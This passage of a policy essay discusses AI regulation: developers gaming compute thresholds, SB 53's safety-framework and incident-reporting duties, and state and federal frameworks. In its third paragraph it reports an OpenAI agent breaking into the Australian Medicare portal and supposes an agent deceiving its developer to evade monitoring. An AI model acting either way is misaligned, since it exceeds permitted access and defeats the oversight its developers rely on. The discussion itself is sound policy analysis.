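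A better test would be to check whether models cluster just below a threshold. If researchers found 30 models just below it and only five just above, with no similar gap before the law passed, that would suggest developers were adjusting their models to avoid the rule. Economists look for the same pattern in incomes around tax thresholds. Researchers would need accurate figures for training compute, which developers seldom publish.

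### Rules about procedure

A law could tell companies how to manage risk without specifying the types of risk. SB 53 does much of this. It gives large developers duties that they can't avoid by renaming a product. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

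The law still needs categories to specify who must follow the procedure and when. SB 53 applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its fullest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It also uses the category "critical safety incident" to determine what developers must report. When an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, there were no reports of deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion. The law would probably not have required a report of such a breach unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

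Procedures can also encourage companies to be vague. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and a specific promise is easier to break than a general one. Anyone can check whether a company kept a promise to delay release if a model passes 60% on a named test, so a company that promises only to "take appropriate measures" has much less to fear from a regulator.

Paz is sceptical of procedures because audits and certificates can multiply while the harm moves somewhere less visible, and companies with large compliance departments may simply be better at managing appearances. Paz wants regulators to treat each rule as an experiment, simulate how companies might respond, and revise the rule when harm appears elsewhere. Simulations could expose some loopholes before a law takes effect, but they depend on assumptions about what companies will do. A company planning a year of training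 also needs rules that stay fixed for at least that long.

Procedures handle dangers that nobody has identified yet better than lists of risks do. A duty to investigate incidents covers a new kind of failure as soon as someone notices it, whereas lawmakers may take years to add a category to a list. This advantage depends on defining "incident" broadly, which would bring in more trivial reports as well as more early warnings.

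American states have mostly adopted modest versions of these rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events through June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law. The US government said it wanted a federal framework that would override the states' differing rules. Laws that copy industry practice are easier to pass and follow, but they also copy the gaps in company policies, including limits that outsiders can't verify and fixed lists of risks.

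Developers have also proposed frameworks. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the companies building the most capable models should have to test them for "a defined set of catastrophic risks". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal OpenAI had published eight days earlier because it specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the definitions of thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would carry out assessments. The institute concluded that policymakers would have to do much of the work of specifying these.
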